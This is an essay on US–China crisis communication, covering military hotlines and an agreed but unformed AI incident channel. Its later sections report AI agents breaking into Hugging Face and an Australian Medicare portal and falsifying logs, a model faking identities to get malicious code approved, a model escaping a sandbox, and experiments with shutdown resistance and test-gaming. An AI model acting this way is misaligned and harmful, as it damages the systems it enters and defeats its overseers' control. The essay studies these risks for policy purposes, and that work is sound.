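In 2014 the US and Chinese militaries adopted rules of behavior for encounters between their ships, and the next year they added rules for aircraft. The rules are similar in content to the Soviet ones but are not binding. According to the Pentagon, Chinese aircraft made more than 180 risky intercepts of American planes in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole decade before. The Pentagon reported a decline after Biden and Xi met that November. Like the naval counts, these figures come only from the American side, which is their main weakness. Still, the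 rules did not change after the meeting, so the decline probably came from a change in what Chinese commanders wanted their pilots to do.

China has also cut off contact as a punishment. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled calls between regional commanders, working meetings between the defense ministries and the maritime consultations. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes this as suspending "the hotline", but I-Media's more detailed list does not include the 2008 telephone link. That link was still of little use in February 2023, when Beijing refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request for a call after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

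Biden and Xi agreed to restore contact in November 2023. The Pentagon welcomed this, but Xi had removed his defense minister a few weeks earlier and had not named a new one. Pentagon spokeswoman Sabrina Singh said that Defense Secretary Austin would meet his counterpart once it was known who that would be, according to haqqin.az, an Azerbaijani news site. UA.News reports that contacts remained limited.

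Part of the difficulty is that the two governments disagree about what such channels are for. The Americans want them most when relations are bad. Some Chinese officials have argued that a reliable safety system would encourage American ships and planes to operate closer to China, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. A government that thinks this way can see leaving the phone unanswered as useful pressure. Chinese officers may also be unable to answer quickly because they need political approval first.

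### The unsigned memorandum

By September 2026 China had become the more eager side. On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Beijing announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to a brief Xinhua dispatch, *Urgent* (2026). The announcement appeared in a one-page Chinese readout that CBS News described as light on details.

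I-Media noticed that the American list of results did not mention the military memorandum. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which summarizes the American fact sheet, reports the AI incident channel but no military memorandum. The reverse happened with the Shenzhen understanding, which an American official announced and the Chinese account left out. Each side seems to have publicized the military promise it wanted more.

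I-Media predicted that the two militaries would sign soon, and there was some reason to expect this. The American armed forces had long asked for better channels. Xi had also called for regular dialogue between the militaries and better crisis mechanisms, as a reporter noted in an exchange with the Chinese defense ministry that Xinhua published on 10 October.

U.S. and Chinese officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to a Pentagon account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon's principal director for China and a Chinese senior colonel led the two sides. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that the Chinese ministry confirmed the meeting ten days later and counted it as the fourth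 of the crisis communications working group. Neither government's account mentioned signing an agreement.

The *South China Morning Post* then published an explanation for the delay, which ABC Color's *Estados Unidos y China negocian un acuerdo para prevenir crisis militares* (2026) relays. Three anonymous sources said the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed over how much the memorandum should cover. One of them thought that Beijing wanted to finish it and that the American side could not decide whether to commit to even a minimally useful text. The same source claimed that this had already happened at the September summit, which would explain why the American list left the memorandum out.

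The memorandum was probably still unsigned at the beginning of December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, reports only that the militaries had been working to finalize it in November. The article lists recent military meetings in detail, so it would almost certainly have mentioned a signing if one had been public. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, which gave their officials another deadline.

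Even a signed memorandum might not help much in a nuclear crisis. According to analysts cited by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the working group meets at too low a level, and the existing arrangements suit only tactical incidents such as a collision at sea. If the new text only improves those arrangements, it could prevent another incident like Hainan but would do little to help a president decide whether a missile warning was real. The memorandum's scope, which American agencies are arguing about, therefore matters more than when it is signed.

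### What the Soviet case had that this one lacks

Some of the conditions that helped in the 1970s are present. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, which gave officials the kind of deadlines that helped finish the naval agreement in 1972. The two militaries are also meeting regularly again. While the presidents were in Shenzhen, officers met in Shanghai for the maritime consultations and reviewed how the 2014 rules had worked over the year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*. These meetings resemble the annual Soviet–American review, provided the officers discuss real incidents and Beijing does not cancel them in the next dispute over Taiwan.

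The biggest missing condition is a negotiation about nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration did not mention talks on reducing arsenals, which China has consistently refused, arguing that its own is much smaller. The five original nuclear powers, including the United States, China and Russia, had used the same sentence in a January 2022 statement. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and no arms agreement between the five followed.

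Another difference is that the Soviet Union accepted limits on missiles once it had about as many as the United States, so a freeze would not leave it behind. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, similarly argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. China can already do terrible damage to the United States, but its reason for refusing is that a limit at today's numbers would lock in American superiority.

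The American and Chinese navies are also in less similar positions than the American and Soviet navies were. By the 1970s the Soviet fleet sailed all over the world and wanted the same freedom of movement as the American one, so both benefited from rules for safe encounters. American and Chinese forces meet mostly near China, where Beijing objects to the American patrols themselves. A rule that makes those patrols safer can look to China like permission for them. This may change as Chinese ships spend more time off distant coasts and start to need the same protection.

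China may also reach nuclear parity with the United States. If its arsenal keeps growing, Beijing will eventually lose its main argument against arms talks, and Washington will have a stronger reason to want them. The path to an agreement would then resemble the one to SALT I, because the buildup would have done more to bring China into talks than any earlier promise about human control.

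## The case for starting with frontier AI: a shared interest in not losing control

Cold War hotlines and naval rules were useful but did little to bring about arms control. If early agreements rarely lead to much else, the two governments should start with the danger they most need to reduce. Supporters of starting with frontier AI think this danger is loss of control. Their argument relies on self-interest, as does the case for starting with military nuclear AI. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou would threaten the country that built it as well as its rival, so each government should want to prevent an escape even if it cares nothing for the other.

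The argument works if four things are true:

1. Both governments see loss of control as a danger to themselves.
2. It is a larger danger than AI in nuclear command and control, or is growing faster.
3. Experts can share some safety knowledge without strengthening the rival.
4. Scientists and civilian bodies can do the work when the two militaries will not talk.

The third has the best support, as long as the knowledge is about testing and reporting, not how to train models. The first is weakest on the American side, because Trump has publicly dismissed the danger.

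### What Chinese officials mean by loss of control

Chinese officials have been writing about loss of control since at least September 2024, when TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI, published a safety framework. The framework warned that future AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. The 2025 edition made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about the subject in that edition.

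The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats the danger as less distant. The committee wrote that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed what they can foresee and control. But the framework is guidance, not law, and it also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

Chinese regulators have so far concentrated on smaller failures. In May 2026 three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behavior. The authorities have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

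Xi used broader language in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, calling on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026).

A Chinese official who calls AI dangerous may mean something other than loss of control. In September 2026, according to The Standard, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. An American hacker could use such a model against China while keeping it fully under control, so a shared interest in preventing accidents would not remove that fear.

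### What American officials mean

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a risk of frontier AI. But in September 2026, Trump called fears about AI a hoax and told the UN that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control it (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Hours before he met Xi that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

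In the Chinese account of the meeting, Trump told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate on it. Stan notes that the White House had not published its own account by the next morning. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts Xi's openness to setting limits with Trump's long-standing opposition to guardrails. Trump sounded more willing to accept rules in November, but he has given little sign that he fears losing control of AI.

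Other Americans take the danger more seriously. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap*. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write in *Ahead of Beijing* that they had gone to China in the spring as researchers and policy practitioners and "made the American case" on loss of control. They could explain why some Americans are worried, but they could not promise that the president shared that worry.

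Like the US and Chinese governments, many other governments worry less than the experts do. Before a UN dialogue on AI in 2026, the organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most kinds of participants ranked safety first, but governments ranked building their own capacity first. At the dialogue, a White House adviser emphasized adoption and economic growth.

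### Agreement among experts

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by leading scientists, officials and policy experts. Some people in both countries feared that AI might escape human control or improve itself explosively. A group of computer scientists at Peking University wrote that such an "intelligence explosion" would be catastrophic by default. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, told American senators that loss of control could become possible within a few years.

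But Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their findings can show that the worry exists in both countries, but not how common it is. MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, also had a reason to look for agreement when it compiled its list of Chinese statements.

Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. Officials from the two countries may differ more than the experts do. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, not as a threat to human survival.

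Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, sorts loss of control into three levels of severity, which it calls deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. They range from misbehavior that people can correct to a disaster they cannot recover from. The two governments' views are closest on the mild cases, such as an agent that leaves its test environment, but many supporters of starting with frontier AI worry most about the severe ones. Officials could still begin with the mild cases, because developers would want to detect those anyway. The governments may not agree later, however, on how much to give up to prevent the severe ones.

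### Which danger is growing faster

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, while a superintelligent system that nobody could stop might kill everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) therefore argues that such a system's escape could be far worse than the other two risks it discusses. But comparing the dangers of nuclear war and superintelligence also requires probabilities, and nobody has reliable estimates for either.

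Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the American company Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. There is no record of past disasters to test his estimate against, and GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* calls loss of control the most debated of the risks that both countries recognize.

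The claim that the danger is growing faster is easier to defend. Gruetzemacher (2026) calls loss of control a legitimate near-term concern because AI systems have schemed, deceived people and resisted shutdown in recent experiments. Developers also release more capable agents every few months, while armed forces replace their command systems slowly.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI in nuclear command adds a constant 0.1% a year to the chance of a catastrophe, while loss of control adds only 0.01% this year but doubles annually. Loss of control would be the larger annual risk by the fifth year, at 0.16%, and the larger cumulative risk by the sixth. If it doubled every three years instead, the annual risks would not be equal for about ten years. So someone who starts with frontier AI for this reason is relying mainly on a guess about how fast that risk will grow.

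Even if loss of control is the bigger danger, an agreement on it might do less good than one on military nuclear AI. Removing a tenth of a small risk would help more than removing a hundredth of a risk five times as large. If competition between companies causes most of the danger of losing control, a shared safety test might remove very little of it.

### What rivals could share

American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety without any agreement between their governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often co-write AI safety papers with Americans, and that it was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. However, a large majority of American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author, and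 published papers may reveal little about what companies keep secret.

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which such cooperation could backfire:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leader.
- It could expose other national secrets. To estimate what an AI hacker could do to a power grid, for instance, researchers have to know the grid's weaknesses.
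- It could let a partner cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides built.

They then compare four areas of research. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used. Protocols are written procedures, including standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

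| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

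Bucknall and colleagues judge protocols and verification the safest areas for cooperation. Negotiators who write a protocol mostly set down what both sides already know. An inspector who verifies a claim only has to confirm or reject it. For instance, an inspector can check a developer's claim that it trained a model on a certain dataset without finding out everything else about the training. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed foreign observation flights but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

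A partner who helped design a verification tool could still build in a flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

The ratings are the judgments of 22 authors, none of whom works at a Chinese institution. A Chinese official might worry more than they do about letting foreign inspectors into a data center. The ratings also leave out how much good each kind of cooperation would do. A protocol may be safe to write because it changes little, while a developer could learn from an evaluation that its model is dangerous.

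Other papers differ on which areas suit cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several countries, cites Bucknall and his co-authors but includes some risk evaluations among the promising areas. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information while competing for customers. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting.

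### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States has helped a rival with safety before. In the early 1960s it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a crew from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher command. Americans were safer if a Soviet officer could not start a nuclear war on his own.

In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) argues that whether such help is possible depends heavily on how complex the technology is. An American could explain an early lock in a few sentences by describing a coded switch in the arming circuit and a code kept at headquarters. Soviet engineers could then build their own without seeing an American warhead.

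Later locks were harder to share because engineers built them deeper into the weapon. An American explaining why a thief could not get around one might have had to reveal how the warhead worked. Sharing complex safety technology also takes a lot of trust, partly because it involves practical skills that people learn by working together.

American and Russian weapons scientists built that kind of trust in the 1990s by working together for years to secure Russia's nuclear materials. In the same decade, Washington decided not to share its locks with China, despite the two countries' history of scientific contact. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that cooperation on nuclear science, nuclear power and civilian safety began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s. China was a latecomer eager to learn, and the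 United States was far ahead. Civilian contact was apparently not enough for the United States to share a technology so closely tied to weapon design.

The AI equivalent of an early lock would be a precaution that a developer could explain without describing its model, such as a rule that an agent being tested cannot reach the internet unless two employees approve. Methods for training a model to behave well are more like the later locks, because they are closely tied to the rest of the model's design.

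### Testing for shutdown resistance and training it away

Suppose an American laboratory wants to know whether its model resists being shut down. Testers give the model a long task, such as sorting a thousand files, in a closed environment. Halfway through, they tell it the computer will shut down after the next file, and they leave the shutdown program where the model could delete it. They run the test 200 times and count how often the model interferes. Then they repeat the test, this time clearly instructing the model to allow the shutdown, because a model that interferes only without that instruction may just be trying to finish the task.

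The laboratory could give this method to a Chinese company in a few pages of instructions and code. The company could run the test on its own model and keep the results private. The test would not make the model more capable, and sharing it would not reveal how the Americans trained theirs.

The two sides would benefit from agreeing on test details such as the number of runs. If a model never interferes in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and 20 runs would leave much more uncertainty. Such tests could also fill a gap in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese laboratories acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them. TC260's 2026 framework, as MIRI summarizes it, already covers reports of AI systems resisting shutdown, so American scientists would not have to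 introduce its drafters to the subject.

Suppose the American laboratory has also found a training technique that prevents the resistance. Its engineers create thousands of long tasks, sometimes tell the model to stop in the middle, and reward it for stopping. They also reward it for finishing when nobody tells it to stop, since otherwise it might learn to give up early. To share the technique, they would have to explain how they create the tasks, score the model's behavior and balance the rewards.

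A Chinese developer could use much of the same knowledge to train more reliable agents, which customers want. Bucknall and colleagues give the similar example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and can make it both safer and more useful. Judged by their four risks, the training technique is therefore a worse candidate for sharing than the test, mainly because it could help the rival catch up.

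However, the test does not fix the problems it finds. A company that finds its model resisting shutdown and does not know how to correct this might release the model anyway. If an accident in China could spread to the United States, Americans might be better off sharing the fix, even if they lost some of their lead. Officials would have to weigh a smaller chance of disaster against a shorter lead, with no common unit for comparing them.

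Sharing a fix could also backfire. Hatz summarizes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety improvements can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The test is therefore better to share first because little can go wrong with it, even though the fix might eventually do more good.

### Whether tests reveal capabilities

Critics can reply that even a test teaches a rival something about capabilities, and many tests do. Testers use special techniques to find out the most a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues point to the instruction to "think step by step", which improved models' results on many tasks and which developers later built into some models. Testers who want to know whether a model could help make a biological weapon also need to know how people make such weapons.

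The shutdown test avoids most of these problems because testers mainly want to see what the model does by default. But a weak model might leave the shutdown program alone only because it cannot find the program. The testers would then need to draw out the model's best performance, and they could want to keep their techniques secret.

A developer could also train its model to pass the exact test without removing the tendency it tests for. To prevent this, the two sides could share the general method and some practice scenarios but keep the final test scenarios private, though each side would then have less reason to trust the other's results.

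Secrecy may not protect a technique for long. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project Hatz reviews, argues that key AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. If he is right, a country that withholds a safety technique gains only a short advantage, while its rival may build more capable systems without the technique.

### Scientists as go-betweens

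The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the best-known expert talks on the subject. Leading Chinese and Western scientists met in England in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024), the participants have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the Shanghai meeting dealt with misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals people did not intend.

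The participants have agreed on specific proposals as well as general concerns. In 2023 they called for red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system that crossed them, and for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing the next year, they warned that misuse and loss of control could pose catastrophic or even existential risks.

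Their ideas could reach Chinese policymakers through Yao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He signed the first three statements, according to the participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and helps lead a national AI safety body that China founded in February 2025. MIRI describes that body as the country's AI safety institute. His roles do not prove that the dialogues influenced Chinese policy, because officials could have reached similar views from domestic research or from news of accidents.

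More recent exchanges have included politicians. In April 2026 Sanders publicly discussed the dangers of superintelligence with two prominent Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. An account from Tsinghua University described the event as a "rare alignment" between Chinese and American scholars, though none of the participants was negotiating for a government.

Experts hold talks on nuclear security as well as frontier AI. In July, NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, held unofficial talks with Chinese partners on risks such as the theft of nuclear material, although political competition had derailed the official talks (NTI, 2026). But frontier AI has an advantage because civilians can often examine the technology themselves. A university researcher can download a Chinese model and test whether it resists shutdown, but cannot test the software in a Chinese missile-warning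 center.

By November 2026, the two militaries were talking again, so the fourth premise was not urgent. But China cut off several military contacts in 2022, and talks among scientists could continue if that happened again. They cannot replace official talks, however, because scientists cannot make a laboratory follow the standards they write.

### Whether the concern is real

Either government could pretend to fear loss of control in order to slow the other down. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development in September 2026, the state-run *China Daily* made this accusation, describing their appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reports. The Chinese foreign ministry criticized "fearmongering" the same day. A day later, its spokesman said that countries should strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according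 to ETV Bharat. These positions are consistent if Beijing believes the danger is real but distrusts the people proposing a slowdown.

Burdensome action at home is better evidence of sincerity than a speech. China's rules for AI agents create work for Chinese developers as well as foreign ones, and a government that only wanted to slow Americans would have little reason to do that. But a state that values political control might want such rules anyway, so they do not prove that Beijing fears a superintelligent system. It would be strange to suspect Trump of pretending to be concerned, because he has mostly claimed not to be worried. Beijing has more reason to suspect the American companies, which would keep their lead if everyone slowed down together.

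Another reason to start with tests and protocols instead of limits on development is that they depend less on either side's sincerity. If an American scientist shares a shutdown test, a Chinese laboratory can run it and see whether it works, whatever the scientist's motives. But if Washington proposes that both countries pause training, Beijing has to worry about whether the Americans will really stop.

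### The knowledge companies hold

In Ding's nuclear cases, the American government controlled the technology and could decide to share it. But private companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI, so Washington would have to persuade or force an American company to give a Chinese competitor something it had paid to develop. The company might also worry about legal trouble at home.

Outsiders can test many Chinese models without Beijing's help because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. Britain's AI Security Institute recently tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the model got around the institute's sandbox. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their leading models, and Chinese researchers have less access to the best American models. An exchange of test results would therefore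 probably teach Chinese researchers more than it would teach the Americans.

Published weights don't show how a model behaved during training, how its developer tried to fix a fault, or whether a newer internal model has the same fault. Even the Chinese and American governments would need the companies' cooperation to learn these things. A company might refuse to share its training methods but agree to report a failed shutdown test on a common form, which would need only the model's name, the number of runs and what the model did.

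## How a US–China channel for AI incidents could work

A government can warn its rival about a runaway AI agent without explaining how it was trained, so an incident channel should be easier to agree on than an exchange of safety methods. Trump and Xi agreed to set up such a channel in September 2026, but by the end of November neither government had announced who would run it, which incidents it would cover, what a warning would contain or when it would open.

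### What the two governments agreed

The American and Chinese texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council and Xinhua wrote "in November 2026".

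They differ more on what to call the technology. According to the White House fact sheet, the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference could matter if the two sides ever write rules for the channel. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, so an official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could argue that no "SI incident" has ever happened.

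Neither text mentions loss of control. ChinaTechNews quotes Xi speaking to Trump about guarding together against the "misuse or malicious use of AI", which describes hacking better than an AI agent escaping human control. According to Stan, the original American proposal covered AI incidents that count as national security threats, which could include both. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent made that proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of it. The leaders' agreement followed within a week, which may be why it has so little detail.

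Bessent gave more detail in a 10 November speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology, and to alert each other directly to "serious" incidents. Neither official text uses the word "serious". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about incidents involving its own models.

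He did not say what would make an incident serious. UDN says the channel is for "major" AI emergencies, which is no more precise. China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout after the Shenzhen summit, according to NDTV, but neither government announced when the channel would open.

### The incidents of 2026

Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents did the most to show why a channel is needed. In one, Hugging Face knew about the break-in to its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

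In the other case, on 18 June, an agent got into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the government heard about it on 10 September.

An Anthropic model also caused concern. According to ChinaTechNews, it emerged in August that the model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

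None of these cases was between the United States and China. Hugging Face is an American company, and Australia is an American ally that had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thinks a hotline could help but is unsure how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

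For a warning to help in such a case, five things have to happen:

1. The company notices what its system has done.
2. A rule makes the company tell its government.
3. The government decides that the incident is serious enough to pass on.
4. Someone tells the other government.
5. The other government believes the warning.

### Who has to report what

Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who specializes in China, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Both countries have some relevant rules, but neither set would reliably supply a channel with warnings.

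The clearest American duty to report AI incidents is in a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since January 2026, it has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". No federal law appears to impose a comparable duty on AI developers. China's closest equivalent is a set of cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, that cover damage to computer networks from almost any cause.

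| | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Operators of networks, whether or not they make AI |
| What they report | Among other things, a loss of control that causes death or injury | Damage above a set size, such as a leak of more than a million people's data |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other operators |
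| Main recipient | The state's emergency services office | Cyberspace regulators, and also the police for critical infrastructure |

California's rule applies to the right companies but leaves out many incidents that a foreign government would want to hear about. An agent that quietly enters a health portal and injures nobody may not count. The Hugging Face case is more likely to count, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and those agents falsified logs. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California can pass reports to the federal government but does not have to.

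China's rules require much faster reporting, but mainly from the victim. If a foreign AI agent shut down a hospital in Chengdu, the hospital would have to report the incident within hours, though it might not know that an AI system was responsible. If a Chinese company's agent shut down a hospital in Chicago, the company's own network would be undamaged, so it might not have to report anything to Beijing. Chinese authorities are still drafting their mandatory safety standard for AI agents.

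The channel gives both governments a practical reason to regulate their own companies, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an intrusion that OpenAI has not reported. This is the kind of spillover Haas described, but within frontier AI.

### The Medicare dates as a test

The Australian government heard about the intrusion 84 days after it happened. If the portal had been in China and the incident channel had already been open, Beijing would also have heard after 84 days, assuming OpenAI still told Washington on 10 September and Washington passed on the news within the hour.

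The intrusion went unnoticed for 44 to 74 days, until OpenAI became aware of it sometime in August. The government heard about it 10 to 40 days later.

A reporting rule could have shortened only the second part. If OpenAI found out on 1 August, a 15-day deadline like California's would have expired on 16 August, 25 days before the government heard. If it found out on 31 August, the deadline would have been 15 September, and the company would have met it anyway. Even with China's four-hour deadline, more than half of the 84 days would have remained.

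Faster detection would therefore have helped most, and a channel could speed it up if it also carried questions. A Chinese official who saw strange activity on a portal in June could ask whether an American company was running agents that might explain it. US officials would then ask the companies, and OpenAI would have a reason to search its records for that address and date. This would work only if the portal's operator noticed something, but the Hugging Face dates show that a victim can notice first. Bessent's description of the channel, as reported, covers only warnings about a country's own models.

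A warning in September would still have been somewhat useful. The agent would probably have finished by then, but the operator could have closed the gap and checked what the agent had read. The warning would have been less useful if Chinese investigators had found the intrusion in July and spent two months treating it as American espionage.

### Setting the threshold

Triolo expects the trigger to be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would more likely focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

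Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings, since an agent has to get into a hospital's computers before it can shut them down, but it would also produce many more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American agents enter Chinese systems without permission 1,000 times a year and do serious harm in ten of those cases. Triolo's trigger would produce almost three warnings a day, 99% of them about minor events, and the people reading them would soon stop paying attention. Chan's trigger would produce ten warnings a year, each after the damage had begun.

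The two governments could exchange a weekly list of intrusions that are over and did little damage, and send an immediate alert when an agent is still active or has caused serious harm. The American proposal's standard, a threat to national security, would be harder to apply. Officials can usually establish whether an agent is still running, but they can argue for weeks about whether it threatens national security. A government embarrassed by one of its own companies would also have a reason to decide that it does not.

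Triolo's definition would not have required the US or China to tell the other about the Medicare case, because Australia is a third country. That may be reasonable for a bilateral channel. But an agent that has broken into one country's portal may try another's, so Beijing would have had some interest in an early description of it.

Such a channel would suit accidents in AI research better than deliberate attacks, though Melanie Sisson, Chan's colleague at Brookings, wants the two governments to discuss both. A developer usually knows what its own experiment was supposed to do, but a government may need months to work out who carried out an attack. A government that was carrying out the attack itself would not send a warning. The channel could still carry alerts about criminals who use AI, since neither government controls them.

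### Who would answer

Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told the French news agency AFP that he wanted to know whether the agreement defines an incident and "who sits at each end", The Straits Times reported.

Triolo thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests frontier models. China could use the national AI safety body it founded in 2025. Both have people who would understand a message about an AI agent's behavior, but neither was set up to alert senior officials at any hour.

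Bessent and He Lifeng, the trade officials who lead the dialogue, can reach their presidents quickly, but neither can judge a technical report. The line would work better if engineers staffed it and each government named one senior official whom its engineers could call directly.

The two countries set up a similar channel in 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi agreed that each country would respond to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. They added a hotline for requests that were not resolved. Bessent's description does not include two-way requests of this kind. The arrangement faded after 2017 as relations worsened. Beijing has also left American military calls unanswered even when the line worked, so a new agreement should set a deadline for replies as well as provide a hotline.

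Washington has also limited what the channel could become. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. That position would allow two national offices to exchange messages, but probably not a joint body that could investigate a company.

### An accident that looks like an attack

The Hugging Face intrusion would have looked to its victim like a hostile operation, because hundreds of agents worked together and tried to hide what they had done. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect an American intelligence service. A message from Washington calling the intrusion an accident might not have helped much, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing.

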